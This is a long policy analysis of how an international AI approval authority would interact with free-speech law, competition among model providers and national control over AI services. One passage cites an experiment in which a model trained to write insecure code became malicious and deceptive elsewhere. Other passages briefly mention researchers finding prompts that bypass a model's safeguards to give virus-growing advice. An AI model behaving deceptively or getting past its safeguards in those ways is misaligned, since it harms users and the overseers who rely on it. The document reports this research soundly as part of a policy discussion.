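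Italy has twice restricted a chatbot without testing its political answers. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and ways to object to the use of their data.

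In January 2025 the same authority issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order concerned their handling of data, so it did not stop an Italian university from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running the model on its own computers.

These orders deprived Italians of a source of information, though they did not censor a viewpoint. The 2023 order also came close to judging content, because the authority complained that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and a regulator that applies this rule to a chatbot has to consider the chatbot's output.

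### What international law would require

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". It therefore covers the users of a foreign chatbot as well as its developer. Governments may restrict this freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.

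The law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not give officials unlimited discretion. India's first advisory and the private letter that the United States sent to Anthropic would both have had difficulty meeting these requirements. A published limit on help with biological weapons could meet them. The authority would still have to keep its exact test questions secret, because they contain dangerous information and because developers could otherwise train models to recognise them. An independent reviewer would then need to check that the questions stay within the published rule.

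Preventing biological attacks clearly serves national security and public health. Italy's orders protected the rights of others. Loyalty to a political system is not on the list, but a government can describe almost any criticism as a threat to public order. The necessity requirement is supposed to prevent this by making the government show that a narrower measure would not work.

Necessity is also the main difficulty for an authority that blocks whole models. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, concluded in General Comment 34 (2011) that restrictions on websites should generally apply to specific content, and that generic bans on sites are incompatible with Article 19. By the same reasoning, an authority should prefer a filter to a ban if the filter works. Blocking a whole model would be easier to justify if its weights are open, because users who download them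 can remove the filter.

The covenant would not bind the authority directly, because only states can join it, but members that had ratified it would keep their obligations. The United States has ratified it, but its courts do not let individuals sue under it. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so one of the two governments with a veto under the draft agreement would have no treaty duty to respect Article 19.

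### Is a model's output speech?

American constitutional law is stricter, but it matters here only if what a model writes counts as speech. The first prominent ruling on that question came in May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her teenage son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

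Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She wanted to know what made the output expressive, and the company had mostly compared it with video games and social media. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in an earlier case about whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove from a website. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

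Free-speech groups objected. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, warned that officials could ban chatbots that criticise the government if AI output were unprotected. EFF argued that such output can reflect the choices of developers and users, and that users have a right to receive it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) adds that officials could dictate what models must say. These warnings describe what a government might do if courts denied AI output all protection, a question Conway did not decide.

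Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to treat model output as the user's speech and the model as a tool, like a paintbrush, with no rights of its own. They also expect listeners' rights to matter, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A later version of their work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, more cautiously concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation.

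Later cases have not settled the matter:

- xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, but Lawfare reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case went to an appeals court.
- In August 2026 another federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he treated the feeds as users' speech and not the platforms'. A chatbot writes new text instead of passing on other people's posts, so this reasoning may not carry over.
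- OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a victim, who says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan, disputes that defence.

Lawsuits and legislation can influence model outputs even without an approval system. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. It argues that developers facing such claims will block whole subjects because they cannot check every answer in advance. A new California law will restrict what companion chatbots may output to minors, including "excessive praise or flattery", and FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* considers such terms too vague. An approval authority would add to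 these pressures and could prevent a model from ever being released, whereas a developer who loses a lawsuit usually pays damages after the model has produced the output.

### American law on approval in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, the stopping of speech before anyone has heard it. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a cinema owner deliberately showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's law lacked safeguards. Under the ruling, a censor must approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, the censor must prove that the film is not protected speech, and the court must rule promptly.

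Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI could satisfy these requirements if it had clear standards, fast decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Courts might not demand all the safeguards if a rule had nothing to do with the content of a model's output.

They want developers to show that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must for a new drug. This is hard to reconcile with Freedman, which puts the burden of proof on the government. Perhaps a regulator could require test results from the developer but still have to support a refusal with evidence. That would work if the model had helped testers design a pathogen. It would work less well if the regulator's only reason for refusing was that nobody understood the model well enough to call it safe, which is the situation safety cases are meant to address.

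The draft agreement would fall far short of the standard in Freedman if its members applied its training rules to the release of models. It sets no deadline for inspectors, does not limit their grounds for refusal, and gives developers no appeal to a court. An American company might still be able to sue the American officials who enforced a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Companies and users in many other countries would have no equivalent remedy.

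### Dangerous knowledge and political opinion

The best reply to these objections is that testing a model for dangerous capabilities doesn't require judging the opinions in its output. For example, testers could measure whether a model helps untrained people produce a virus that they could not have made with a search engine. The result doesn't depend on the model's answers about Tiananmen Square or Narendra Modi. Developers of every political persuasion face the same test, and the American and Chinese governments both have reason to want it. Mark and Scher compare a block on bioweapon instructions to a ban on conduct, and contrast it with DeepSeek's refusal to criticise the Communist Party.

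This answers much, but not all, of the worry about censorship. As Mark and Scher concede, instructions for a weapon are still speech, and a rule that filters text by subject would probably face the strictest form of judicial review, in which the government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more than it needs to. They think the government could succeed. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

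The argument for restricting information can weaken once the information has spread. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Similarly, it would be hard to justify refusing to approve a model as necessary if an open-weight model that could provide the same dangerous information were already available. The case for refusal would be much stronger if the model were substantially more helpful for dangerous purposes than anything public.

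Neutral tests can also affect unrelated speech. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive in other conversations, and research suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. A developer might therefore train a model to pass a biology test and accidentally change how it discusses public health. Filters also make mistakes, so a student asking about vaccines may get no answer. An authority could measure both effects by checking how often a model refuses harmless questions and whether its political answers changed, but it would then be collecting information about political answers, which a narrow test was supposed to avoid.

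The greater danger is that members would add new subjects to the test. Once a model must pass a biology test to run on any declared chip, the authority could add questions about "social stability" through the same approval process. A government that already asks such questions at home, as China does, might see this as a small extension.

### Persuasion

Some capabilities are dangerous because they affect opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how well AI models change people's minds. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again.

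AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model increased it by about 21 pence.

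The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they gave. The models wrote 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to similar length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

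An authority could try to limit this capability without favouring an opinion by measuring how far a model shifts people's views on a range of issues and refusing any model that exceeds a limit. But a model is persuasive largely because it can explain a subject quickly and in detail, which also makes it a good tutor. The slow, brief version that matched human debaters would be a much worse product for almost every purpose. The limit would also be hard to defend under American law, since the Supreme Court held in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) that a state may not suppress speech because it finds it too persuasive.

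A limit could also reward bias. Suppose the authority sets it at 10 points, averaged over both sides of each issue. A model that moves people 11 points whichever side it argues would fail. A model that moves them 14 points towards the government's position and refuses to argue the other side would average 7 and pass. The authority could correct this by requiring similar results on both sides, but it would then have to decide which disputes have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Members of an international authority would disagree about Taiwan, abortion and many other issues.

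Testing for accuracy looks more promising, because some models were much more truthful than others in the experiments. An authority could check claims about dates or published statistics fairly objectively. But political arguments often depend on which facts to include and how to interpret them, and officials who judged those choices would be judging the argument itself.

The harm is also less certain than harm from a biological weapon. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants were paid to have long conversations with strangers, and people who are free to leave may give an AI campaigner far less time. But people who use the same chatbot every day might hear its arguments hundreds of times,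 and nobody yet knows whether such effects add up. On present evidence, a government would struggle to show that blocking a persuasive model was necessary.

Even if the approval test ignored persuasion, it would not be neutral, because companies could still decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give the suppliers of persuasive models great influence even if everyone had equal access to them. An authority that controlled approval might gain the same influence over all suppliers at once. Without such an authority, users can at least compare models whose makers chose differently, as long as several independent suppliers remain.

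## What would approval do to competition between AI providers?

An approval system can leave users with fewer suppliers even if it never refuses a model. Review takes time and money, exposes business secrets, and may apply to new models but not old ones.

### Delay before release

The best AI model rarely stays the best for long. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third of that time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A 30-day review, the longest the US executive order of June 2026 allows, would last about 60% as long as that median.

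The leader would lose 60% of its lead only if approval delayed it longer than its competitors. Suppose company A has a leading model ready on 1 March and company B has a better one ready seven weeks later. If both wait 30 days, A still leads for seven weeks, and the delay mostly hurts users, who get both models a month late. If only A has to wait 30 days, it leads for 19 days. If A waits 50 days and B doesn't wait at all, A never leads, so an unequal delay can decide which company wins.

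Companies could shorten the wait by submitting a model while they finish their own tests. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before its limited release. A small lead on an index may also matter less to customers than one would think from the ranking. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are only 0.3 points apart, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than 11 points wide.

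In practice, the delays probably wouldn't be equal. In late June 2026, American officials were restricting the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in different ways, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Other companies' models remained available. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter commentary, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the order against Anthropic and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Z.ai's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, although investors may have been responding to the new model as much as to the ban.

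Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If American companies alone had to wait a month for approval, the average gap would shrink to about six months. An authority that reviewed both countries' models could avoid this imbalance only if it reviewed them equally quickly.

The rules for updates could matter even more than the length of the first review. A company that improved its model every month and waited 30 days for each approval would always be serving a version at least a month old, with any security flaws it had since fixed. The American restrictions on GPT-5.6 also covered Terra, a cheaper model in the same family. OpenAI claimed that Terra performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the cost (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).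 For many purposes Terra was therefore a price cut, and most customers had to wait for it. Officials did have some reason to examine it, because OpenAI also reported that all three GPT-5.6 models had become better at cyberattacks.

An authority could let companies make small updates after notifying it, and require full reviews only for large changes. This would help existing providers more than new ones, which have no approved model to update. The authority could reduce that advantage by letting a new provider use the shorter procedure if its model was no more dangerous than a competitor's approved model.

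### Models that already exist

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would affect competition far more than a 30-day wait would. Its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would protect the owners of larger models finished before the agreement takes effect. There were already 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training size to show how far behind a new company would start.

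| Existing model | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the limit | Years of progress needed to match it within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that training efficiency keeps tripling each year. Epoch AI labels the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even the smallest model in the table is well above the limit.

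Smaller developers catch up today by using better training methods. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5 and scores almost the same on Epoch AI's index (149.7 against 150.0), but may have used only about a seventh of the computation. The draft would prevent this kind of catching up by restricting research into more efficient training. If the restrictions worked, an entrant could wait far longer than the table suggests and still be unable to train an equal model.

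An entrant could instead start from an open-weight model. The draft would let it train the model further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of what DeepSeek V4 Pro has received. That might be enough to adapt the model to legal work or a new language. It probably wouldn't close a large gap in general ability, especially since the owners of better models could add the same amount of training to theirs.

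At the recent pace of progress, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, was roughly seven months behind the best models. Without an agreement, open-weight developers can expect to reach those models' mid-2026 level while the leaders move further ahead. The draft would make the gap more or less permanent.

Competition would still protect customers who don't need the best model. Any host with enough chips could offer an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which would keep its price close to the cost of running it. Customers who needed something better would have fewer choices. At least five companies had models that scored higher than GLM-5.2 in Epoch AI's table, but if one of those companies failed or withdrew its model, nobody could train a replacement.

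The owners of existing models could also benefit from limits on hardware. The draft lets the Executive Council cap annual world production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and "modest expansion". If demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips, a new provider would have to outbid established ones for them. At first, however, the ban on large training runs would free many chips for inference, which could make them cheaper to rent.

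### Hosts and reviewers with a stake in the result

A company that hosts AI models often sells its own too. Amazon's position in the Fable case shows why this could be a problem for an approval system. AI Central reports that Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, was its main cloud provider, and sold competing models that the American order did not affect. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

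None of this shows that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor. Amazon stood to lose money as Anthropic's investor and host, and AI Central reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a source who said the government asked for Amazon's opinion, but it is unclear whether the researchers ran their tests on request. Still, a host with no investment in its customer would have had less to lose from a shutdown.

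Pooled compute could give hosts a formal role in such decisions. The chatbot company would depend on its host's records to prove that it was only doing inference. A host that sold its own chatbot could guess the company's launch date from the size of its compute order, and could delay the launch by supplying incomplete records. The authority could collect its own measurements. Before acting on a host's warning, it could also test all comparable models, including the host's, for the same weakness. Hosts should still be able to report flaws, because they may find dangerous ones that nobody else has noticed.

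Reviewers can create a similar conflict. To get a medium-sized training run approved under the draft, a developer must show the technical body its code and data, and the body shares information about the run with the United States and China. Inspectors are not allowed to take data out of the facility, but they can remember good ideas they see there. An established company that only runs old models would not have to reveal how it trained them, whereas a new company might have to reveal the method that is its main advantage.

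The method would also need to be on the technical body's list of approved techniques. Established methods would probably be on the list from the start, but a company with an unusual approach would have to persuade officials to add it before trying it at that scale.

Because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve such a run, the French company Mistral would need written permission from the home governments of most of its largest competitors. Both countries must approve because they don't trust each other to enforce the limits, but this arrangement gives companies from other countries little protection against commercial favouritism. Inspectors from a third country and a right of appeal would help.

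### The cost of review

Thorough testing can take almost as much computing for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion. The Telegraph India reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. That equals about 220,000 hours on an H100, based on the chips' speeds at 16-bit precision. The chatbot company could do that much testing on its 2,000 chips in less than five days, but a firm with 16 chips would need about 19 months.

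Medical devices offer some of the best evidence on how approval costs affect competition. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve high-risk devices before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to enter a new device market spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the second. She estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. An earlier version of the paper (Stern, 2014), which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among later ones.

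Earlier research had found the opposite pattern for drugs, where pioneers had an advantage. As FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* explains, drugs are more alike than devices and regulators have reviewed them for decades. Unclear procedures seem to have caused the delay for devices, because approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% once the FDA explained what an application should contain and how it would be judged. The delay had little to do with how new the technology was.

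In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied established types of device that the FDA had moved into a category with lighter review, comparing them with similar devices whose category had not changed. Moving device types from the strictest category to the middle one increased entry by 600% among companies new to the FDA's process, and the largest gains in innovation came from small, inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not increase significantly.

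A survey that Rogers cites found that a middle-category review cost companies $24 million on average and took ten months. Most of the 204 firms surveyed were young, and they may have had reason to exaggerate. If reviewing an AI model cost that much, a provider with 1.2 billion users would spend 2 cents per user, while one with 100,000 users would spend $240. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour for an H100, the largest training run the draft permits would cost about $700,000, so the review would cost about 34 times as much as renting the chips.

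Evidence from Europe is harder to interpret. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* examines software that counts as a medical device, which is more like an AI model than a pacemaker is. It finds that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market. But according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that Europe's slower approvals reduce innovation rested, until recently, largely on companies' own reports.

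The lesson about clear procedures probably applies best to AI. Kundu notes that when officials restricted GPT-5.6, it was unclear what a customer needed to qualify for access. An authority could avoid much of that uncertainty by publishing the general requirements of its tests and a deadline for decisions.

The longer approval times that Stern found for pioneers may affect competition differently in AI. Small firms sometimes pioneer medical devices, but the companies that lead in general AI are already very large. If the first model at a new level of capability had to wait longest for approval, the delay would fall mainly on those companies and give smaller ones time to catch up.

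Rogers's results are a weaker argument against reviewing frontier models than against reviewing ordinary ones. He studied mature devices whose risks were well understood, and warns that relaxing review too early can increase danger. He also thinks that lawsuits partly replaced review as a reason for companies to make safe products. Lawsuits would work poorly for an AI catastrophe whose damage exceeded everything the company owned. For ordinary models, an authority could require a much cheaper review or none.

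### How common rules could help smaller firms

An authority could also remove some of the advantages that large companies have now. It could run safety tests at its own expense, or charge fees in proportion to revenue. Once its testers found a way around one model's safeguards, they could try it on every other model, which would cost much less than having each company discover it separately. If thirty countries accepted the same set of tests, the chatbot company would not have to repeat them for each country.

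Approval could also help a new company find customers. A school may trust OpenAI because it knows the name, but it has no easy way to judge an unfamiliar provider. If both had passed the same tests, the school could pay more attention to price and quality. Rogers notes that supporters of FDA review similarly argue that it can increase demand and encourage new companies to enter the market.

Shared facilities could give smaller firms better access to chips if the operators had to rent chips to everyone on the same terms. Scher and colleagues offer access to AI infrastructure as a reason for countries to join their agreement, but they don't require data centres to treat competing companies equally. Members would have to add that rule, and someone independent of the hosts would have to check prices and waiting times.

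Free tests and equal access to chips would help new companies host models and build products with them, but would not let anyone train a model equal to those the draft protects. Members could require the owners of those models to license them to other hosts at a reasonable price, which would create competition without new training. But each additional host would be another place where someone could steal the weights.

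## Could a country still decide which AI services its people use?

A country that joined an approval regime could normally still ban a service the authority had approved, but it would find it much harder to provide one the authority had refused. A ban needs only a law and some enforcement, whereas a large service needs chips, most of which the authority would supervise.

### When the authority and the government disagree

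| | The government allows the service | The government bans the service |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority approves it** | People can use it if a company offers it to them. | People lose it in that country only. |
| **The authority refuses it** | The government can provide it only on chips outside the regime. | People lose it, and the government cannot bring it back alone. |

Even if both approve a service, the company's home government can still stop it. Foreign users lost Fable in June 2026 even though their own governments had not objected.

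A government can usually enforce a ban on a service that the authority has approved. It can block the company's website, stop payments to it and forbid local data centres from hosting the model, although some people will find ways around these measures. An agreement could remove this freedom by requiring members to admit every approved service, much as trade agreements limit a country's right to exclude foreign goods. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such requirement.

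A country loses control mainly when its government wants a service and the authority refuses it. The service then can't run on declared chips, even if the government approves it. The government could run it on clusters too small to need declaring or, if the agreement allowed it, buy the service from a data centre in a non-member country. A country that could do neither would have to persuade the authority or leave the agreement.

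Even a refusal that the government agrees with constrains later governments. If voters elect a party that promised to lift the ban, the new government will still need the authority's consent.

These conflicts arise only if the authority approves models or services. If it approves only workloads, the government keeps both choices as long as inspectors can verify the chips.

### A health service loses its model

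Suppose a national health service uses an AI model to summarise patients' records and draft letters for 200,000 staff. The model runs on 2,000 H100s in a declared data centre inside the country. Researchers abroad discover a prompt that makes the model give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, and the authority removes the model from the approved list. If the chips check that list, the model will not start the next time the operator loads it. Otherwise the operator could keep running it, but inspectors would probably find out.

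The health minister might reasonably disagree with the decision, because only identified doctors and nurses can use the system and switching it off will delay treatment. The authority could reply that an employee might misuse the model or steal its weights, and that a virus could spread beyond the country's borders. A sensible compromise would let the hospitals keep this one closed service, or give them several months to change models. But preserving the country's choice this way would require the authority to learn more about its hospitals, because it would have to examine who uses the service and for what.

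Without an exception, the health service would need chips that the authority doesn't monitor. On the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4, one cluster of 16 H100s can serve about 29,000 people, so seven clusters could serve the whole staff. They would have to run separately, because networked clusters would count as one cluster. The health service would also need the model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic do not hand over. If the agreement banned the model itself, and not just its use on declared chips, this plan would break the agreement even if nobody detected it.

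A government could prepare for this by keeping a smaller approved model ready on its own computers. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports practical experiments and concludes that AI-based public services can work well on-site at modest cost. That makes a fallback plausible for routine letters. The hospitals would still have to test the smaller model for medical errors in advance, since they could hardly do so in the week after a shutdown.

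### What the draft agreement leaves to other members

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no list of approved models, so it would not create this exact problem. But a technical body that answers to the United States and China would oversee the health service's data centre. The country would have to register the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available. The technical body would have to pass everything it received or generated to the American and Chinese governments. Sensitive sites could get less intrusive inspections, but the technical body would decide how to inspect each one.

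Other members can give their views but have little power over decisions. Each sends a representative to the division that classifies AI research and may suggest amendments, which the Executive Council need not adopt. All may attend a review conference every three years. Between conferences, the Council chooses which of them may join its discussions. A member that suspects another of breaking the rules can demand an explanation within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Council decides, and it can order a country that broke the rules to give up AI hardware.

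Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects existing power. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and they think a small Council can change the rules more quickly. They expect other countries with significant power might negotiate a seat. A country with little power would have to rely on one of the two members to use a veto on its behalf.

The drafters argue that countries should join because members could keep using AI. They compare the offer to nuclear safeguards, under which a country without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material if it lets inspectors check that the use is peaceful. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but non-members could rarely buy them and might also lose access to APIs. If members had credible evidence that an outside country was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would let members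 sabotage that country's data centres or, as a last resort, attack them.

A government's view of this offer will depend on whether it shares the drafters' fear that unsupervised chips could lead to human extinction. If it does, the realistic alternatives are supervised chips or no chips, and supervision lets people keep services they would otherwise lose. A government that doubts the danger will see the offer as a threat, because it can already run chips without foreign inspectors and would join mainly to avoid losing what it has.

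The offer lets members keep using chips, but no article obliges an American or Chinese company to supply them with a model. A country that relied on Claude through an API could follow every rule and still lose access because of a US government order.

### How much choice countries have now

Most countries already have limited control over their supply of AI, as President Macron acknowledged when he gave his warning in June. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 35, while no other country released more than eight, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index cited by National Law Review.

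Many governments have responded by funding national projects, often called "sovereign AI". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of these projects. About 70% of them have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of the partners are American, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

A country can depend on another country that is itself dependent on a third. India is developing models for its own languages through the Sarvam project, but it also plans a supercomputer financed by the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates have their own open-weight models and have put about $148 billion into AI since 2024, yet they still need American chips, which come with export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Kenya can offer geothermal power for a data-centre campus, but it relies on foreign hardware and platforms.

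Many national models also have foreign origins. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (CNAS, 2026) finds that most projects that disclose their base model started with a foreign open-weight model and trained it further. Three-fifths of those foreign bases are American, and Meta's Llama models appear in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base.

Chinese models were largely absent from national AI projects before 2025 but are now used in such projects in six countries. Singapore switched its main national model, SEA-LION, to a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the Emirates' K2 Think also builds on Qwen. Chinese models are even more popular among developers in general. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had Chinese bases in September 2025. France's Mistral is the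 main alternative. The blog post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects that used Mistral's models, but the newest dates from February 2025.

A country that runs and adapts a foreign model itself still has more control than one that rents access through an API. CNAS observes that most governments understand sovereignty as the ability to run, change and govern a model at home, even if someone else created it. Once a ministry has Llama's weights and enough chips, neither Meta nor the American government can shut the model down just by ordering it. The ministry still depends on others for better models and replacement chips.

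Companies that sell "sovereign" products make a similar compromise. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, find that most products from smaller companies depend on foreign technology. In practice, sovereignty often means having several suppliers, so that none can cut a customer off completely.

Some governments want more independence than this. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national programme because Naver's model relied on components that someone else had trained. CNAS counts 21 projects that train models from scratch below the frontier, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

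The draft agreement would restrict both approaches. Its limit on training new models would apply to national projects too, and adapting an existing model would become harder beyond a certain size. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a project that adapted a 70-billion-weight version of Llama would reach 10²² FLOP after this many tokens:

10²² ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 billion tokens

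That is enough text for a substantial adaptation. Any larger run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and no run could exceed about 240 billion tokens. A country that wanted to teach Llama its own language thoroughly might therefore need permission from two foreign governments, whereas today it can download the model and begin.

### The European Union's power over its market

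A large market gives governments another kind of influence. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability in the European Union, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

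This power could affect models well beyond Europe, because a developer may change its model everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version. It is weaker against open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The Commission holds this power, so European countries have already pooled part of the decision. An individual country can still act under other laws, as Italy did with its data-protection orders.

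Europe's power to regulate AI services mainly helps it refuse or change them. If the US government forbade a company to serve foreigners, the Commission could fine the company or exclude its other products, but neither step would restore Europeans' access to the model. An international authority would leave Europe in a similar position. If the authority refused a model, the Commission could not authorise it to run on declared chips in France or Germany, though it could still ban models the authority had approved.

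### Dependence on two rivals or on one authority

Today a country that loses access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one, or vice versa. The replacement may be worse, and it may bring political pressure or legal risks. But the rivalry gives smaller countries some bargaining power, and open-weight models give them a fallback that neither supplier can withdraw. A joint American and Chinese authority that approved models could, with one decision, block both alternatives in its members' data centres.

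Joint control could also protect some countries, because China and the United States could each veto penalties against their allies. A country with no close ties to either would benefit less. Washington could still give American companies orders like the one in June, so members would remain dependent on the United States while also answering to a new supervisor.

The agreement could take far more autonomy from France than from Kenya. Kenya now has few large data centres to place under supervision, and it already buys most services from abroad. France would have to accept American and Chinese control over Mistral's larger training runs, as well as supervision of its large data centres.

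Members could reduce the loss by adding a guarantee of supply. For example, the United States and China could promise not to cut members off from approved models except for published reasons, and to give public services time to switch. This might give a country like Kenya more secure access than it has now. The promise would be hard to enforce against the two countries that control the agreement, but if they broke it, other members would at least have grounds for a formal complaint.

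Scher and colleagues could also reply that access to services is only one part of national autonomy. Most governments have no say over whether an American or Chinese company trains a model that could endanger their citizens. If the agreement prevented such training, it would protect them from a decision made abroad. A country that takes this danger seriously might accept less control over its own data centres in return.

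### Satellite television and the consent of the receiving country

Governments argued over a similar question in the 1970s, when satellites were about to send television directly to people's homes. Until then, a government could usually control foreign programmes through local stations, which direct broadcasts could bypass. Many countries wanted the right to refuse these broadcasts, while the United States and several allies defended the free flow of information across borders.

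The United Nations set up a working group on direct satellite television in 1968, at the urging of Canada and Sweden. The debate became serious in 1972, when the Soviet Union proposed a treaty. Malanczuk (1984), in *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen*, explains that the Soviet draft would have required the receiving country's express consent. It would also have banned certain kinds of content and made each government responsible for every broadcast from its territory, including those by private companies. That November the General Assembly voted 102 to 1, with the United States opposed, to take note of the draft and ask its outer space committee to write legal principles.

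The committee tried for ten years to agree on them. Western governments rejected the three main Soviet ideas: prior consent, limits on content and government responsibility for private broadcasts. Communist governments wanted to protect their control of information, but many non-communist developing countries also feared that richer countries' programmes would overwhelm their own cultures.

In 1977 a Geneva conference of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, gave countries outside the Americas their own frequencies and satellite positions for television. It designed the plan to keep each signal mostly within its own country. The rules allowed unavoidable spillover into neighbouring countries without those countries' consent, but deliberately aiming a broadcast at another country now generally required an agreement with it.

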